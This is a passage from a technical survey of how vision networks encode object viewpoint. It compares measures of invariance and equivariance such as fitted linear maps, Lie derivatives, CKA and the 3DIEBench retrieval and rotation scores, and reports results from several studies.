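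The shares also depend on which objects the experimenter picks. In AlexNet's fc7, rotation accounts for 26.8% of the variance for cars but only 4.1% for chairs. Aubry and Russell point out that the chairs are a more diverse collection, so their style takes up more of the variance. With a set of nearly identical chairs, the viewpoint share would be higher in every layer. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that fc7 responds more than six times as strongly when a car turns.

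Aubry and Russell also tested whether they could recover an object's orientation from the activations. They used 1,000 photographs of chairs and rendered every chair model from 36 azimuths and four elevations. For each photograph, they found the rendered picture with the most similar AlexNet activations and compared its orientation with the chair's actual orientation. With pool5 activations, the error was below 20° for 60% of the photographs, compared with 39% for fc6 and 26% for fc7. A randomly chosen azimuth would be within 20° about 11% of the time.

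The decline is large, but the method has the same weakness as the shares. It compares whole lists of activations, so if style has a greater influence on fc7, the closest match will tend to be a chair of similar shape, whatever its orientation. Part of the decline may also come from confusing mirror-image views, since the main components of the fc6 responses are similar for left-facing and right-facing objects. Testing whether a layer still contains the viewpoint requires training a readout to predict it.

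### Loops that shrink and loops that separate

As a camera circles an object, a layer's activations trace a closed loop in activation space. Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, call this loop the object's view manifold. They point out that a network could achieve invariance in two ways. It could shrink each loop towards a point, which would destroy the information about viewpoint. Or it could keep the loops large but move those of different objects apart, so that a classifier can separate the objects while another readout recovers the view.

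Bakry and colleagues looked for these possibilities in a network with AlexNet's architecture. They used photographs of real objects, not renderings. One collection showed tabletop objects on a turntable, photographed from elevations of 30°, 45° and 60°. They kept 34 of its 51 categories and left out objects such as plain balls, which look the same from every side. They tested the readouts on objects and an elevation that the readouts had not been trained on.

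The spread of the loops decreased in almost every successive layer and was very small in the output layer, and the loops occupied fewer dimensions in the last layers. The spread is hard to interpret by itself, because it also depends on the overall size of the activations. So Bakry and colleagues added a measure that doesn't depend on size, namely how closely the similarities between neighbouring views matched those between neighbouring points on a perfect circle. The match was best in pool5 and declined in later layers.

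Pool5 represents viewpoint better than the layers it gets its input from. A layer can't contain more information about the view than the layer before it, but it can present the information in a more orderly form. Bakry and colleagues suggest that pool5 does better because it tolerates shifts in position. If so, small movements of the object's parts across the picture would distort the loop less.

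They then trained a linear classifier to identify the category and a nonlinear regression to estimate the pose. Between the fourth convolutional layer and fc6, the classifier's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 86.7%, while the pose score fell only from 67.4% to 64.4%. They conclude that the network separates the loops but largely preserves them until the output layer, where it collapses them. Aubry and Russell stopped at fc7, so their analysis doesn't cover the output layer.

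The pose scores are based on the angular error divided by 180°, so fc6's score of 64.4% is not the proportion of images with a correct estimate. If the score is one minus the average of this quantity, the average error with fc6 is about 64°, and random guessing would score 50%. This interpretation is uncertain, because a baseline using hand-designed image features scored only 28%, which would be far worse than guessing. The small difference between the two layers suggests that fc6 retains most of the pose information that the regression could find in the earlier layer, but it is less clear how much that was.

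Bakry and colleagues also trained copies of the network further on the turntable photographs. Training on categories reduced each loop in the output layer to about one dimension and lowered its match with a circle from about 0.78 to 0.65, while training on pose raised the match to about 0.9. But training on categories also slightly improved the pose estimates from the earlier layers pool5, fc6 and fc7. A network can evidently learn to ignore viewpoint in its final output without removing viewpoint information from the layers before it.

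### Viewpoint in the top layer of face networks

Face-recognition networks provide a stricter test. They must produce the same output for a person seen from the front and in profile, so they benefit more from discarding viewpoint in their top layer. Researchers usually define this layer as the last one before the output units for individual people, and compare its activations to decide whether two pictures show the same person.

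In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) estimated viewpoint from the top layers (320 and 512 units) of two such networks. They used 24,502 photographs and video frames of 500 people. In each of 20 rounds, they fitted a linear readout to 18,000 images and tested it on the rest. Its estimates of yaw, the angle by which a head turns to the side, were off by about 8.1° for one network and 8.6° for the other. The reference angles were themselves estimated by another program, and pictures of the same people appeared in both the training and test images.

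Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, avoided both problems by rendering laser scans of 140 heads. They rendered each head at yaw angles of 0°, 20°, 30°, 45° and 60° under two kinds of lighting, which gave 1,400 pictures. The main network had 101 layers and was trained on 5.7 million ordinary photographs of 58,020 people. A linear regression on its 512 top-layer activations estimated the yaw of heads that were not used to fit it, with an average error of 6.3°. The error was 7.3° for a second network, and always guessing 30° would give an average error of 17°.

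The same activations identified people almost perfectly. Hill and colleagues found that the probability of two pictures of the same person being more similar than two pictures of different people was 1.000 for the main network and 0.996 for the other. A two-dimensional map of the activations helps explain how both results are possible. Each person's pictures formed a cluster, which divided into two smaller clusters, one for each kind of lighting. Within these, the views lined up in order of yaw. The differences between people were much larger than the differences between views.

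This is the second of the two possibilities that Bakry and colleagues describe, and in such a layer the viewpoint share would be small. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) analysed a 101-layer network with about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people. On average, the person's identity explained 69% of the variance of a top-layer unit, while viewpoint explained 0.2%, and at most 1.8% for any one unit. Yet a linear regression on all 512 units estimated the yaw of new people to within 7.35°.

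For example, suppose one unit outputs 10*i* + *v* and another outputs 10*i* − *v*, where *i* is a number that describes the person and *v* is a number that describes the view. If *i* and *v* vary independently with the same variance, viewpoint explains only 1/101, or about 1%, of the variance of each unit. But subtracting the second activation from the first gives 2*v*, so a linear readout can recover *v* exactly even though both units look almost perfectly invariant.

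The real network requires many more units. With random subsets of units, estimates of yaw were no better than chance at 32 units, and accurate estimates needed nearly half of the 512. Identity needed far fewer, and even 16 units separated people well. The directions in activation space with the most variance mainly distinguished people. Information about viewpoint was concentrated in directions with much less variance, beyond about the 200th when ranked by variance, so an analysis of only the highest-variance directions would miss it.

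In 2016, Parde and colleagues also tested whether some units are consistently invariant. They selected 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile pictures each, and for each person they tested whether each of 320 units responded differently to the two views. The results depended mainly on the person, although the researchers had expected some units to depend on the view for everyone and others for no one. For one person, 55% of the units distinguished frontal from profile pictures. For George W. Bush, 97.5% showed no significant difference. A lack of significance doesn't prove invariance, especially as the number of pictures varied from person to person, but the result is another reason to test each unit on more than one face or object.

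Training to recognize people seems to reduce the information about viewpoint without eliminating it. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, trained a second network to estimate how much information a layer's activations contain about a person's yaw, sex, age and identity. The estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the final layers of two face networks, the estimate was lower for yaw than for sex or age. Comparisons with earlier layers are less reliable because the researchers used only a random selection of channels from the convolutional layers, in one case 11 of 1,024. The estimates for yaw, sex and age all decreased during training, and the one for yaw decreased fastest.

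## Measuring equivariance by comparing features before and after a transformation

Rotating a picture may change a layer's activations in a regular or an erratic way, and neither a viewpoint share nor a single tuning curve distinguishes the two. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing the layer's activations (its features) for a picture and for a transformed copy, and looking for one rule that relates them for every picture. They usually use flips, rotations, shifts and changes of size, which software can apply to any photograph.

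### Fitting a map from one set of features to the other

Lenc and Vedaldi look for a linear rule. For a transformation *g*, they fit a matrix *A* and a vector *b* so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ *A f*(*x*) + *b* for every picture *x*. Given *n* training pictures, they minimize

*E*(*A*, *b*) = *λR*(*A*) + (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*g*(*xᵢ*)), *A f*(*xᵢ*) + *b*).

Here ℓ is the distance between the transformed picture's actual and predicted features, *R* penalizes complicated matrices, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

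The penalty matters because a layer with *d* activations needs a matrix with *d*² entries. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on hand-designed features that record the directions of edges in each small cell of a picture. Predicting a block of 5 × 5 cells from a block of 9 × 9 took about a million coefficients, and they had only 1,000 training pictures. Without a penalty, the fitted map did badly on new pictures.

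These transformations mostly rearrange features, so Lenc and Vedaldi's solution is to allow at most *k* nonzero entries in each row of *A*. For example, if a flip turns three cells *a*, *b*, *c* into *c*, *b*, *a*, each row contains a single 1 and two zeros. With *k* = 5, only 0.2% of the coefficients were nonzero, and the predictions were better than with the other methods they tried. They also require the nonzero entries in a row to come from a small neighbourhood around the place the feature moved from. For a block of 9 × 9 cells, a 3 × 3 neighbourhood cut the fitting time from 281 seconds to 13.

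In a convolutional network the map can be simpler still, because a flip or rotation changes every part of the picture in the same way. The map first moves each activation to its new position, then mixes the channels by applying the same small filters everywhere. After a quarter turn, for example, the channel for horizontal bars has to take its values from the channel for vertical bars.

### How well the mapped features serve the classifier

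To test the maps in AlexNet, Lenc and Vedaldi gave the network transformed pictures and inserted a map after one of its five convolutional layers to compensate. For this they changed the objective to

*E*(*A*, *b*) = *λR*(*A*) + (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*yᵢ*, *h*(*A f*(*g*⁻¹(*xᵢ*)) + *b*)),

where *yᵢ* is the correct label, *h* stands for the layers above the map, and ℓ now penalizes wrong labels. From the third layer on, maps fitted in this way led to far fewer classification errors than maps fitted to match the features, even though the latter matched them more closely.

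The table shows how often the network's first choice of label was wrong. On ordinary pictures, the error was 43%.

| Map inserted after | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% of the width | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 51% | 50% | 53% |

A map applied after the first layer removes almost all the error caused by a quarter turn, and one applied after the fifth layer still removes about two thirds. For changes in size, Lenc and Vedaldi's figures show a map lowering the error from 61% to 50% or less, although they write that it is no better than leaving the features unchanged. That is true only of horizontal flips, which barely affect the network even without a map.

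A map fitted to labels only has to restore the information the classifier uses. The low errors therefore show that a linear map can recover this information after the transformation, but not that all the layer's features are equivariant.

The maps seem to hold for unfamiliar objects. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted some by matching features on pictures without cats, then used them to estimate the angle of cat heads in randomly rotated pictures. With third-layer features, the average error was 15.0°, compared with 13.2° when they rotated the picture itself and recomputed the features. Always guessing the same angle gave an error of 86.9°.

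The maps also help identify invariant channels. A channel is invariant in this sense if its activations before the transformation, moved to their new positions, predict its activations afterward without help from other channels. Lenc and Vedaldi ranked the channels by how much the map relied on each channel's own activations to predict it. They then replaced as many of the map's entries as possible with plain copies without making classification more than 5% worse. The table gives the share of channels that could be copied this way.

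| Layer | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% of the width | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 99% | 44% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 18% | 98% | 22% |

From the second layer on, invariance to size grows until nearly every channel has it, but invariance to quarter turns stays below its first-layer level. The difference probably comes from the training pictures, since objects in photographs appear in many sizes but are rarely upside down or on their side. The difference also means that depth alone doesn't produce invariance to every transformation.

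### Deciding in advance how the features should move

Fitting a separate map for each layer and transformation takes time, and the result depends on the penalty. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the fit by assuming how the output should move. They turn the picture by a small angle *t*, compute the output, and turn the output back by *t*. If the network is equivariant in the assumed way, the result doesn't depend on *t*. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it changes,

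*Lf*(*x*) = d/d*t* [(*g′*ₜ)⁻¹ *f*(*g*ₜ(*x*))] at *t* = 0,

where *g*ₜ turns the picture and *g′*ₜ is the assumed effect on the output. Gruver and colleagues square this rate and average it over the outputs and the pictures to get the local equivariance error.

In an invented example, rotating a picture by 1° changes a classifier's scores for two labels from 3.00 and 1.00 to 2.98 and 1.01. Rotation should not change the labels, so the scores can be compared directly, without first reversing the rotation in the output. The scores change by about −0.02 and 0.01 per degree, and the error for this picture is the mean of the squared rates, (0.0004 + 0.0001) / 2 = 0.00025.

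This measure has the advantage of dividing the network's error among its layers. Each layer adds its own error, which later layers amplify or damp, and these contributions sum to the error of the whole network. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from reducing the resolution and from applying a nonlinear function to each activation. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which turns the image into patches.

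Gruver and colleagues trace these errors mainly to aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse to capture the detail in an image. On a grid of eight points, a wave with six cycles produces the same samples as a wave with two. If the image moves right, the false two-cycle wave moves left, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards. So even a convolutional network is not exactly equivariant to a shift of half a pixel.

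The weak point is the choice of *g′*. Gruver and colleagues rotate each activation map in the plane but leave the channels as they are. If a quarter turn swaps the roles of the channels for horizontal and vertical bars, rotating their maps back does not undo the swap, so the measured error is nonzero even when the layer is equivariant. The total error for a classifier is unaffected because it depends only on how the image and the final scores should transform.

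Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allow for such exchanges. For each channel *c*, they take its map for the turned picture and search all the channels for the one whose original map, once turned, resembles it most:

equivariance of *c* = max over *c′* of *S*(*f*(*g*(*x*))*_c*, *g*(*f*(*x*))*_c′*).

*S* is the similarity between two maps. The invariance score compares a channel only with itself. Its published formula does not rotate the original map, but a test network with rotationally symmetric filters got the expected perfect score, which makes sense only if the map rotates with the image.

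For *S*, Bruintjes and colleagues use Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's average before comparing them. Earlier studies used cosine similarity, without this subtraction. For two-value maps with activations (10, 11) and (11, 10), the cosine similarity is 0.995 although the pattern has reversed, while the correlation is −1. Layers differ in their average activation, so a cosine score may rise or fall with depth for this reason alone.

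### Comparing whole layers without a fixed rule

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) gives each layer separate scores for equivariance and invariance. It treats each position in the layer as a variable and each combination of a picture and a channel as an observation. With 8 × 8 positions, 256 channels and 100 pictures, there would be 64 variables and 25,600 observations. Canonical correlation analysis then finds a weighted sum of the original values across positions and a weighted sum of the transformed values that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way.

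The equivariance score is the average correlation *ρᵢ* over the *r* pairs. The invariance score also asks whether the two sums in a pair use the same weights, *wᵢ* and *vᵢ*:

*S*(inv) = (1/*r*) Σᵢ *ρᵢ* |cos(*wᵢ*, *vᵢ*)|.

If a shift moves a pattern from position 3 to position 4, a weighted sum that used position 3 must now use position 4. The two sums still have a correlation of 1, but their weights no longer overlap, so this pair adds to the equivariance score and not to the invariance score. The invariance score is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues first reduce each set of features to its own main components. The formula compares weights on these components, which may not match between the two sets.

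The method also accounts only for features that move between positions. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) applied it to a network designed to be equivariant to rotation. In that network, rotating the input both turns the feature maps and mixes their channels in a fixed way. The equivariance score dropped as if the rotation had destroyed the information.

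Their own first measure makes no assumption about how the features move. It uses mutual information, which in this case is the number of bits that a layer's output for the original picture provides about its output for the turned one. If *Y* and *Y′* are the two outputs, *I* is their mutual information and *H* is entropy (the average number of bits needed to specify an output), the normalized score is

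NMI = 2*I*(*Y*; *Y′*) / (*H*(*Y*) + *H*(*Y′*)).

In an equivariant layer, *Y′* is *g′*(*Y*). Because the turn can be undone, *g′* can be too, so each output determines the other exactly. The mutual information *I* then equals the entropy of each output, and the score is 1. A score below 1 therefore rules out equivariance.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested this on all 65,536 possible 4 × 4-pixel pictures with two brightness values. They applied one of two standard filters, either the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its surroundings equally in all directions, or the Sobel, which measures how brightness changes from left to right. They then reduced each output to two values and added these up within each quarter of the picture.

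| Turn | Sobel | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1.000 |

A half turn of the image reverses left and right, so the Sobel filter's output changes sign as well as position. A measure that only rotates the old output before comparing it with the new one would report a large error, even though the new output is completely predictable from the old one. After a quarter turn, the filter measures what used to be the change from top to bottom. Images with the same left-to-right change can differ in their top-to-bottom change, so the old output is little help in predicting the new one.

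### Why a perfect score does not prove equivariance

A score of 1 requires only that each output has exactly one partner, which an arbitrary list of pairs would satisfy. When Schlesinger and colleagues left out the filter and kept all 16 pixels, every picture had a unique output and the score was 1. It remained 1 after they re-paired the pictures at random. But with the Laplacian filter and the coarser outputs, random pairing reduced the mutual information from 7.32 bits to 0.82.

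In a real network, two pictures almost never produce identical activations, so nearly any layer would score 1.

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centered kernel alignment (CKA). They compute how similar each picture's features are to those of every other picture, usually as a dot product, and do the same for the turned pictures. This gives two tables of similarities, *K* and *K′*. After centering both tables, they calculate

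CKA = Σᵢⱼ *Kᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ* / √(Σᵢⱼ *Kᵢⱼ*² · Σᵢⱼ *K′ᵢⱼ*²).

Suppose two units respond to three pictures with (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), and rotating the pictures swaps the units' activations. The new activations are (0, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The dot products between the pictures' activation vectors stay the same, so CKA is 1. Any rotation or reflection of the activation space also gives a CKA of 1. But if the first unit's new activations were ten times as large, CKA would fall to 0.49, although the old activations could still be calculated exactly from the new ones.

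CKA can thus miss a regular change, and it can also miss a loss of equivariance. In one test, discarding some positions in a layer raised the true equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA stayed at 0.999. A high value shows that the pictures have kept their similarities to one another. An equivariant layer must preserve these similarities if its map is a rotation or reflection, but a high value doesn't identify the map.

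### What training adds

Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks that process sets of points instead of images. One was equivariant to rotation by design. The other three shared an ordinary architecture, and only one of them was trained on rotated copies of its data, a form of data augmentation. Lower values in both columns should mean more equivariance.

| Network | 1 − CKA | Error from the Lie derivative |
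|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.042 | 0.64 |
| Untrained | 0.460 | 0.25 |

Under CKA, training without rotated data already removes most of the equivariance error, and augmentation reduces the rest by a factor of about five. The Lie derivative ranks the untrained network as the most equivariant and the exactly equivariant network as the least. Schlesinger and colleagues explain that the untrained network's features are nearly constant, so, like a silent unit, they change little when the input rotates. The equivariant network scores badly because its features move in a way that the measure doesn't account for.

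They also tested several kinds of networks on images and simulated physical data, training each combination ten times. Augmentation raised CKA in the last layer for most tasks, including image recognition, but not for adding colour to grey pictures, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they augmented the training images with small random changes of position, size and angle (up to 15°). In the deepest layer of an 18-layer convolutional network, this raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41, so invariance can increase without reducing equivariance. Both scores settled within the first ten of 200 passes through the training data.

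Without augmentation, the same network's equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95 in the early layers, while its invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.28 or 0.34 in the deepest layer (Lin and colleagues give both figures). Two deeper networks of the same type followed the same pattern, but the invariance score of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 in every layer.

Augmentation does not necessarily change equivariance in the early layers. Bruintjes and colleagues trained seven-layer networks on upright digits, digits rotated by multiples of 90°, or rotated digits whose labels included the angle. Equivariance to rotation was about the same in all three networks until the late layers. In the early and middle layers it was much higher than invariance, so the networks had learned rotated versions of the same feature in different channels, even when trained on upright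 digits. In another experiment, training with random crops, which shift the image, increased equivariance to shifts from the middle layers on.

The effect of architecture is less clear. Bruintjes and colleagues found that four convolutional networks were more equivariant in their early and middle layers than two networks of other types, including a vision transformer. But after the final pooling step, the transformer was the most equivariant of the six to rotation. Gruver and colleagues, who measured the final scores of 410 classifiers, found no significant difference between convolutional and other networks of equal accuracy. Both studies can be right, since a network may produce a stable output without having stable layers before it. The studies also used different transformations. Bruintjes and colleagues shifted pictures by whole pixels and rotated them by multiples of 90°, which avoids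 resampling but misses much of the aliasing that Gruver and colleagues measured.

More accurate classifiers in the larger study tended to have smaller equivariance errors. In the cases Gruver and colleagues examined more closely, larger models, more training data and better training methods reduced the error more than an anti-aliasing filter did. But the error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike any in the training set, so equivariance learned from data may be weakest on unfamiliar images.

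### Which measures apply to single units

Only some of these measures apply to single units, and in each case the unit is a whole channel. Bruintjes and colleagues score every channel for both properties. Lenc and Vedaldi can identify invariant channels, but their fitted map describes the whole layer. Gruver and colleagues report the Lie derivative for layers and complete networks, but it could be computed for a single output if the researcher specified how that output should move. The scores of Lin and colleagues, and CKA as Schlesinger and colleagues use it, apply only to whole layers, so a high value could come from a few invariant units or from many units that exchange responses.

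The experiments on images all transform the picture itself, so none of them involves a change of viewpoint. Fitted maps and CKA can also compare rendered views of an object before and after rotation in depth, but measures that rotate a layer's feature maps in the plane cannot.

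## Equivariance to rotation in depth, measured on rendered pairs of views

A linear map can largely undo the effect of a flip or a quarter turn on a network's features. For rotation in depth, an exact map may not exist, because the new view shows surfaces that were hidden in the old one.

The mug with its handle hidden behind it and the cup without a handle look identical, so every network gives them the same features. If their features differ after half a turn, no function can map the shared features to both results. For a unit that outputs 1 when a handle is visible and 0 otherwise, a map fitted to minimize the squared error predicts the unit's average output over the training objects after the turn. If nine out of ten are mugs, it predicts 0.9, which is off by 0.1 for the mugs and 0.9 for the cups. If half are mugs, it is off by 0.5 for both. The smallest possible error therefore depends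 on the collection of objects as well as on the network.

A layer that encoded only a chair's azimuth could avoid the problem and be exactly equivariant, but it wouldn't help tell one chair from another. A layer that also represents shape can be equivariant only on average, or for shapes whose hidden side the network can predict. For example, the far side of a car usually mirrors the near side, so a network trained on many cars could encode the far side before it comes into view.

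### Dividing the error by the distance the features moved

Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, trained networks on pairs of pictures together with a record of how the camera had moved between them. For each camera movement *g*, they measured a normalized error,

*ρ*(*g*) = average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *M f*(*g*(*x*))‖ / ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*g*(*x*))‖,

where *M* is a matrix that should undo the effect of the movement on the features. The denominator is the distance the features moved, and the numerator is the distance that remains after applying the map. If a movement shifts the features by 4 and the map brings them back to within 1 of where they started, the error is 0.25. A perfect map scores 0, and a map that brings the features no closer scores 1.

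Without the division, a network could lower its error by having small activations. But the division also inflates the error for features that are almost invariant. If a movement shifts them by only 0.02 and the map's prediction is off by 0.01, the error is 0.5.

The researchers used NORB, a set of 24,300 photographs of 25 toys taken from a grid of elevations and azimuths. They trained on movements of one step up (5°) or one step to the right (20°), and also tested diagonal movements. They fitted *M* on some of the photographs withheld from training and computed the error on others.

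| Training | One step up or right | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Toy labels only | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Labels, with similar features for neighbouring views | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Labels, with equivariance | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Similar features for neighbouring views, no labels | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Equivariance, no labels | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Training for equivariance alone made the features almost completely equivariant. When the network was also trained to recognize the toys, the equivariance error rose to 0.61, only slightly lower than that of a network trained to give neighbouring views similar features. Jayaraman and Grauman chose the weight of the equivariance term for its effect on recognition, so this result doesn't prove that recognition and equivariance are incompatible.

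Diagonal movements have higher error mostly because they are larger. For the network trained with labels and equivariance, the error was 0.53 for 5° up, 0.68 for 20° to the right, and between 0.69 and 0.71 for the diagonals, each of which includes a 20° turn.

NORB is an easy case for the hidden-surface problem. A 20° turn reveals little new surface, and the withheld photographs apparently show the same 25 toys as the training photographs, so training had already included views of their other sides.

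### 3DIEBench: large turns and new objects

Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) introduced a harder test, 3DIEBench, in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*. They rendered 50 random views of each of 52,472 objects from 55 classes in ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, which gave about 2.6 million pictures. Each view has its own rotation, from −90° to 90° around each of three axes, and its own floor colour, light colour and light position. They varied the light's position so that the shadow would not reveal the object's pose. They reserved a fifth of the objects for validation.

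The dataset records these settings, which give the exact rotation between any two views. Two views of an object can be so far apart that they share few visible surfaces. The two views usually also differ by some rotation in the image plane, so the scores don't isolate rotation in depth.

In the first test, rotation prediction, the researchers freeze the trained network, join its features for two views of an object, and train a small three-layer network to output the rotation between the views. The score is *R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the correct answers, so perfect predictions score 1.

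In the retrieval test, they take the features of one view and apply the model's own map for a known rotation. They then look for the closest match among the 50 views of the same object. A random choice would be right 2% of the time. To measure how wrong the retrieved view is, they write its rotation and the correct one as quaternions *q*₁ and *q*₂ (lists of four numbers that encode a rotation) and compute

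*d* = 1 − ⟨*q*₁, *q*₂⟩² = sin²(*φ*/2),

where *φ* is the angle between the two orientations. The value is 0 for identical orientations, 0.5 for orientations 90° apart, and 1 for 180°.

### Splitting the features in two

Garrido and colleagues also proposed a model, SIE, that assigns invariance and equivariance to different units. Its encoder, an 18-layer convolutional network, outputs 512 features. Training pushes the first 256 to be the same for every view of an object. It also pushes the other 256 to match across views after a map that depends on the rotation is applied to them.

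Earlier models, such as EquiMod and SEN, fed the rotation into the map as an extra input. Training could set the weights on that input to zero and make the map return the features unchanged, so the model learned invariance instead of equivariance. SIE uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to compute the map's whole matrix from the rotation, so the map has to depend on the rotation.

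The table compares SIE with VICReg and SimCLR, which learn without class labels by making the features of two views of an object similar. AugSelf trains SimCLR with the added task of predicting the rotation between the views. The supervised row comes from two separate networks, each trained on one of the tasks.

| Model | Classification accuracy | Rotation *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 84.7% | 0.41 |
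| SimCLR | 86.7% | 0.50 |
| SimCLR with AugSelf | 85.1% | 0.75 |
| EquiMod, original map | 87.2% | 0.47 |
| EquiMod, hypernetwork | 87.2% | 0.60 |
| SIE, all features | 82.9% | 0.73 |
| SIE, invariant half | 82.1% | 0.23 |
| SIE, equivariant half | 80.3% | 0.73 |
| Supervised | 87.5% | 0.76 |

VICReg and SimCLR retain much information about rotation even though their training rewards discarding it. One reason is that the training objective applies to the output of a few extra layers, called the projection head, while the tests use the encoder's features. After the head, both models' scores fall to 0.23, while SIE's falls only to 0.60. As in the networks that Bakry and colleagues studied, most of the invariance appears near the layer where the training objective applies.

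The choice of training pairs matters too. When Garrido and colleagues gave both pictures in a pair the same rotation, so that VICReg was no longer trained to ignore rotation, the rotation score rose from 0.41 to 0.56 and classification accuracy fell from 84.7% to 72.8%. Training on different views of the same object helps recognition but loses some information about pose.

SIE's equivariant half still classifies 80.3% of the objects correctly. Garrido and colleagues suggest that with such large rotations, a network has to encode what an object is to predict how it will look after turning. This fits the hidden-surface problem, since a network can predict a car's far side well from its visible side only if it represents the object as a car.

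In the retrieval test, SIE found the correct view more often for training objects (41% of cases) than for new ones (30%). EquiMod found it in only 5% of cases with new objects, even with the hypernetwork. The average *d* for new objects was 0.29 for SIE and 0.48 for EquiMod, which correspond to constant errors of about 65° and 88°. SIE's map is therefore much better than chance but far from exact.

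How well the map extends to unfamiliar angles is also uncertain. The researchers rotated a table and a car through a full circle, although training had covered only half of it. The retrieved views of the table remained reasonable, but those of the car stopped turning at the largest rotation possible in training. Two objects are too few to show which result is typical.

### Later models on the same benchmark

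*EquiCaps* (Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned map with a fixed rule for how the features should change. Its model has groups of units called capsules. Each capsule outputs the probability that some entity is present, which should be invariant, and a 4 × 4 matrix for the entity's pose. During training, the pose matrix for one view, multiplied by the rotation between the views, has to match the pose matrix for the other.

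EquiCaps scored 0.78 on rotation, compared with 0.73 for SIE and 0.77 for a supervised network in the same study. Its classification accuracy was 83.2%, below SimCLR's 86.7%. Konstantinou and colleagues also created a version of the benchmark in which the objects shift position as well as rotate. When they trained and tested the models on it, SIE scored only 0.45 on rotation, about the same as SimCLR's 0.44, while EquiCaps scored 0.73. SIE's advantage over SimCLR evidently depended on the objects staying in place.

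*seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025) describes a model that learns from short sequences of views. The model encodes each view separately, combines these encodings with the rotations between views into a summary, and predicts the next view's features from the summary and the next rotation. It has no separate objective for invariance or equivariance. The features of individual views still had a rotation score of 0.71, and in a related test the researchers could recover little of the views' rotations from the summary (*R*² = 0.14).

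Without the rotations as input, the score for individual views fell from 0.71 to 0.29, although the model still saw just as many views. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Seeing an object from several sides was therefore not enough for the features to preserve its rotation well.

The model's best classification accuracy, 87.4%, isn't directly comparable with the other models' because the model used five views of each object. With the features of a single view, its accuracy was 82.5%.

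Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable either. Ghaemi and colleagues got only 0.58 for SIE and 0.35 for SimCLR. They trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000, but this explains little of the gap, since in the original study SIE had already reached 0.72 after 1,000 passes. They also reduced the pictures from 256 × 256 to 128 × 128 pixels, which may have mattered more.

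*In-Context Symmetries* (2024) presents ContextSSL, a model that learns to be invariant or equivariant to rotation depending on the examples it receives as context. ContextSSL has the highest rotation score in the paper's comparison, 0.74, but its training includes predicting the transformation, which is close to what the test measures.

### Decoding the angle and finding a map

A high rotation score shows that a readout can recover the angle, but the features need not change in the same way for every object. Suppose that two units encode a chair's azimuth *θ* as (cos *θ*, sin *θ*) and a car's as (cos *θ*, −sin *θ*), while a third unit indicates which object is present. A nonlinear readout can recover *θ* exactly for both objects. But as the objects turn, the chair's point moves anticlockwise and the car's moves clockwise, so no single linear map can describe both changes. If chairs and cars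 are equally common, the best linear map for a quarter turn predicts (0, 0) for the first two units in every view.

AugSelf scores 0.75, almost as high as the supervised network, but it has no map from one view's features to another's. Garrido and colleagues therefore do not count it as equivariant.

The retrieval test comes closer to measuring equivariance because it requires a map that works for objects that were not in the model's training data. The table gives Konstantinou and colleagues' results for five models on 3DIEBench. CapsIE is an earlier capsule model with a learned map.

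| Model | Rotation *R*², encoder | Rotation *R*², after the projection head | Correct view retrieved, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEN | 0.51 | 0.24 | 2% |
| EquiMod | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2% |
| SIE | 0.73 | 0.60 | 30% |
| CapsIE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 36% |
| EquiCaps | 0.78 | 0.73 | 48% |

SEN and EquiMod have moderate rotation scores in the encoder but retrieve the right view no more often than chance. Retrieval uses the features after the projection head, where their rotation score is only 0.24, so this result does not show that their encoder features encode the angle without a regular map.

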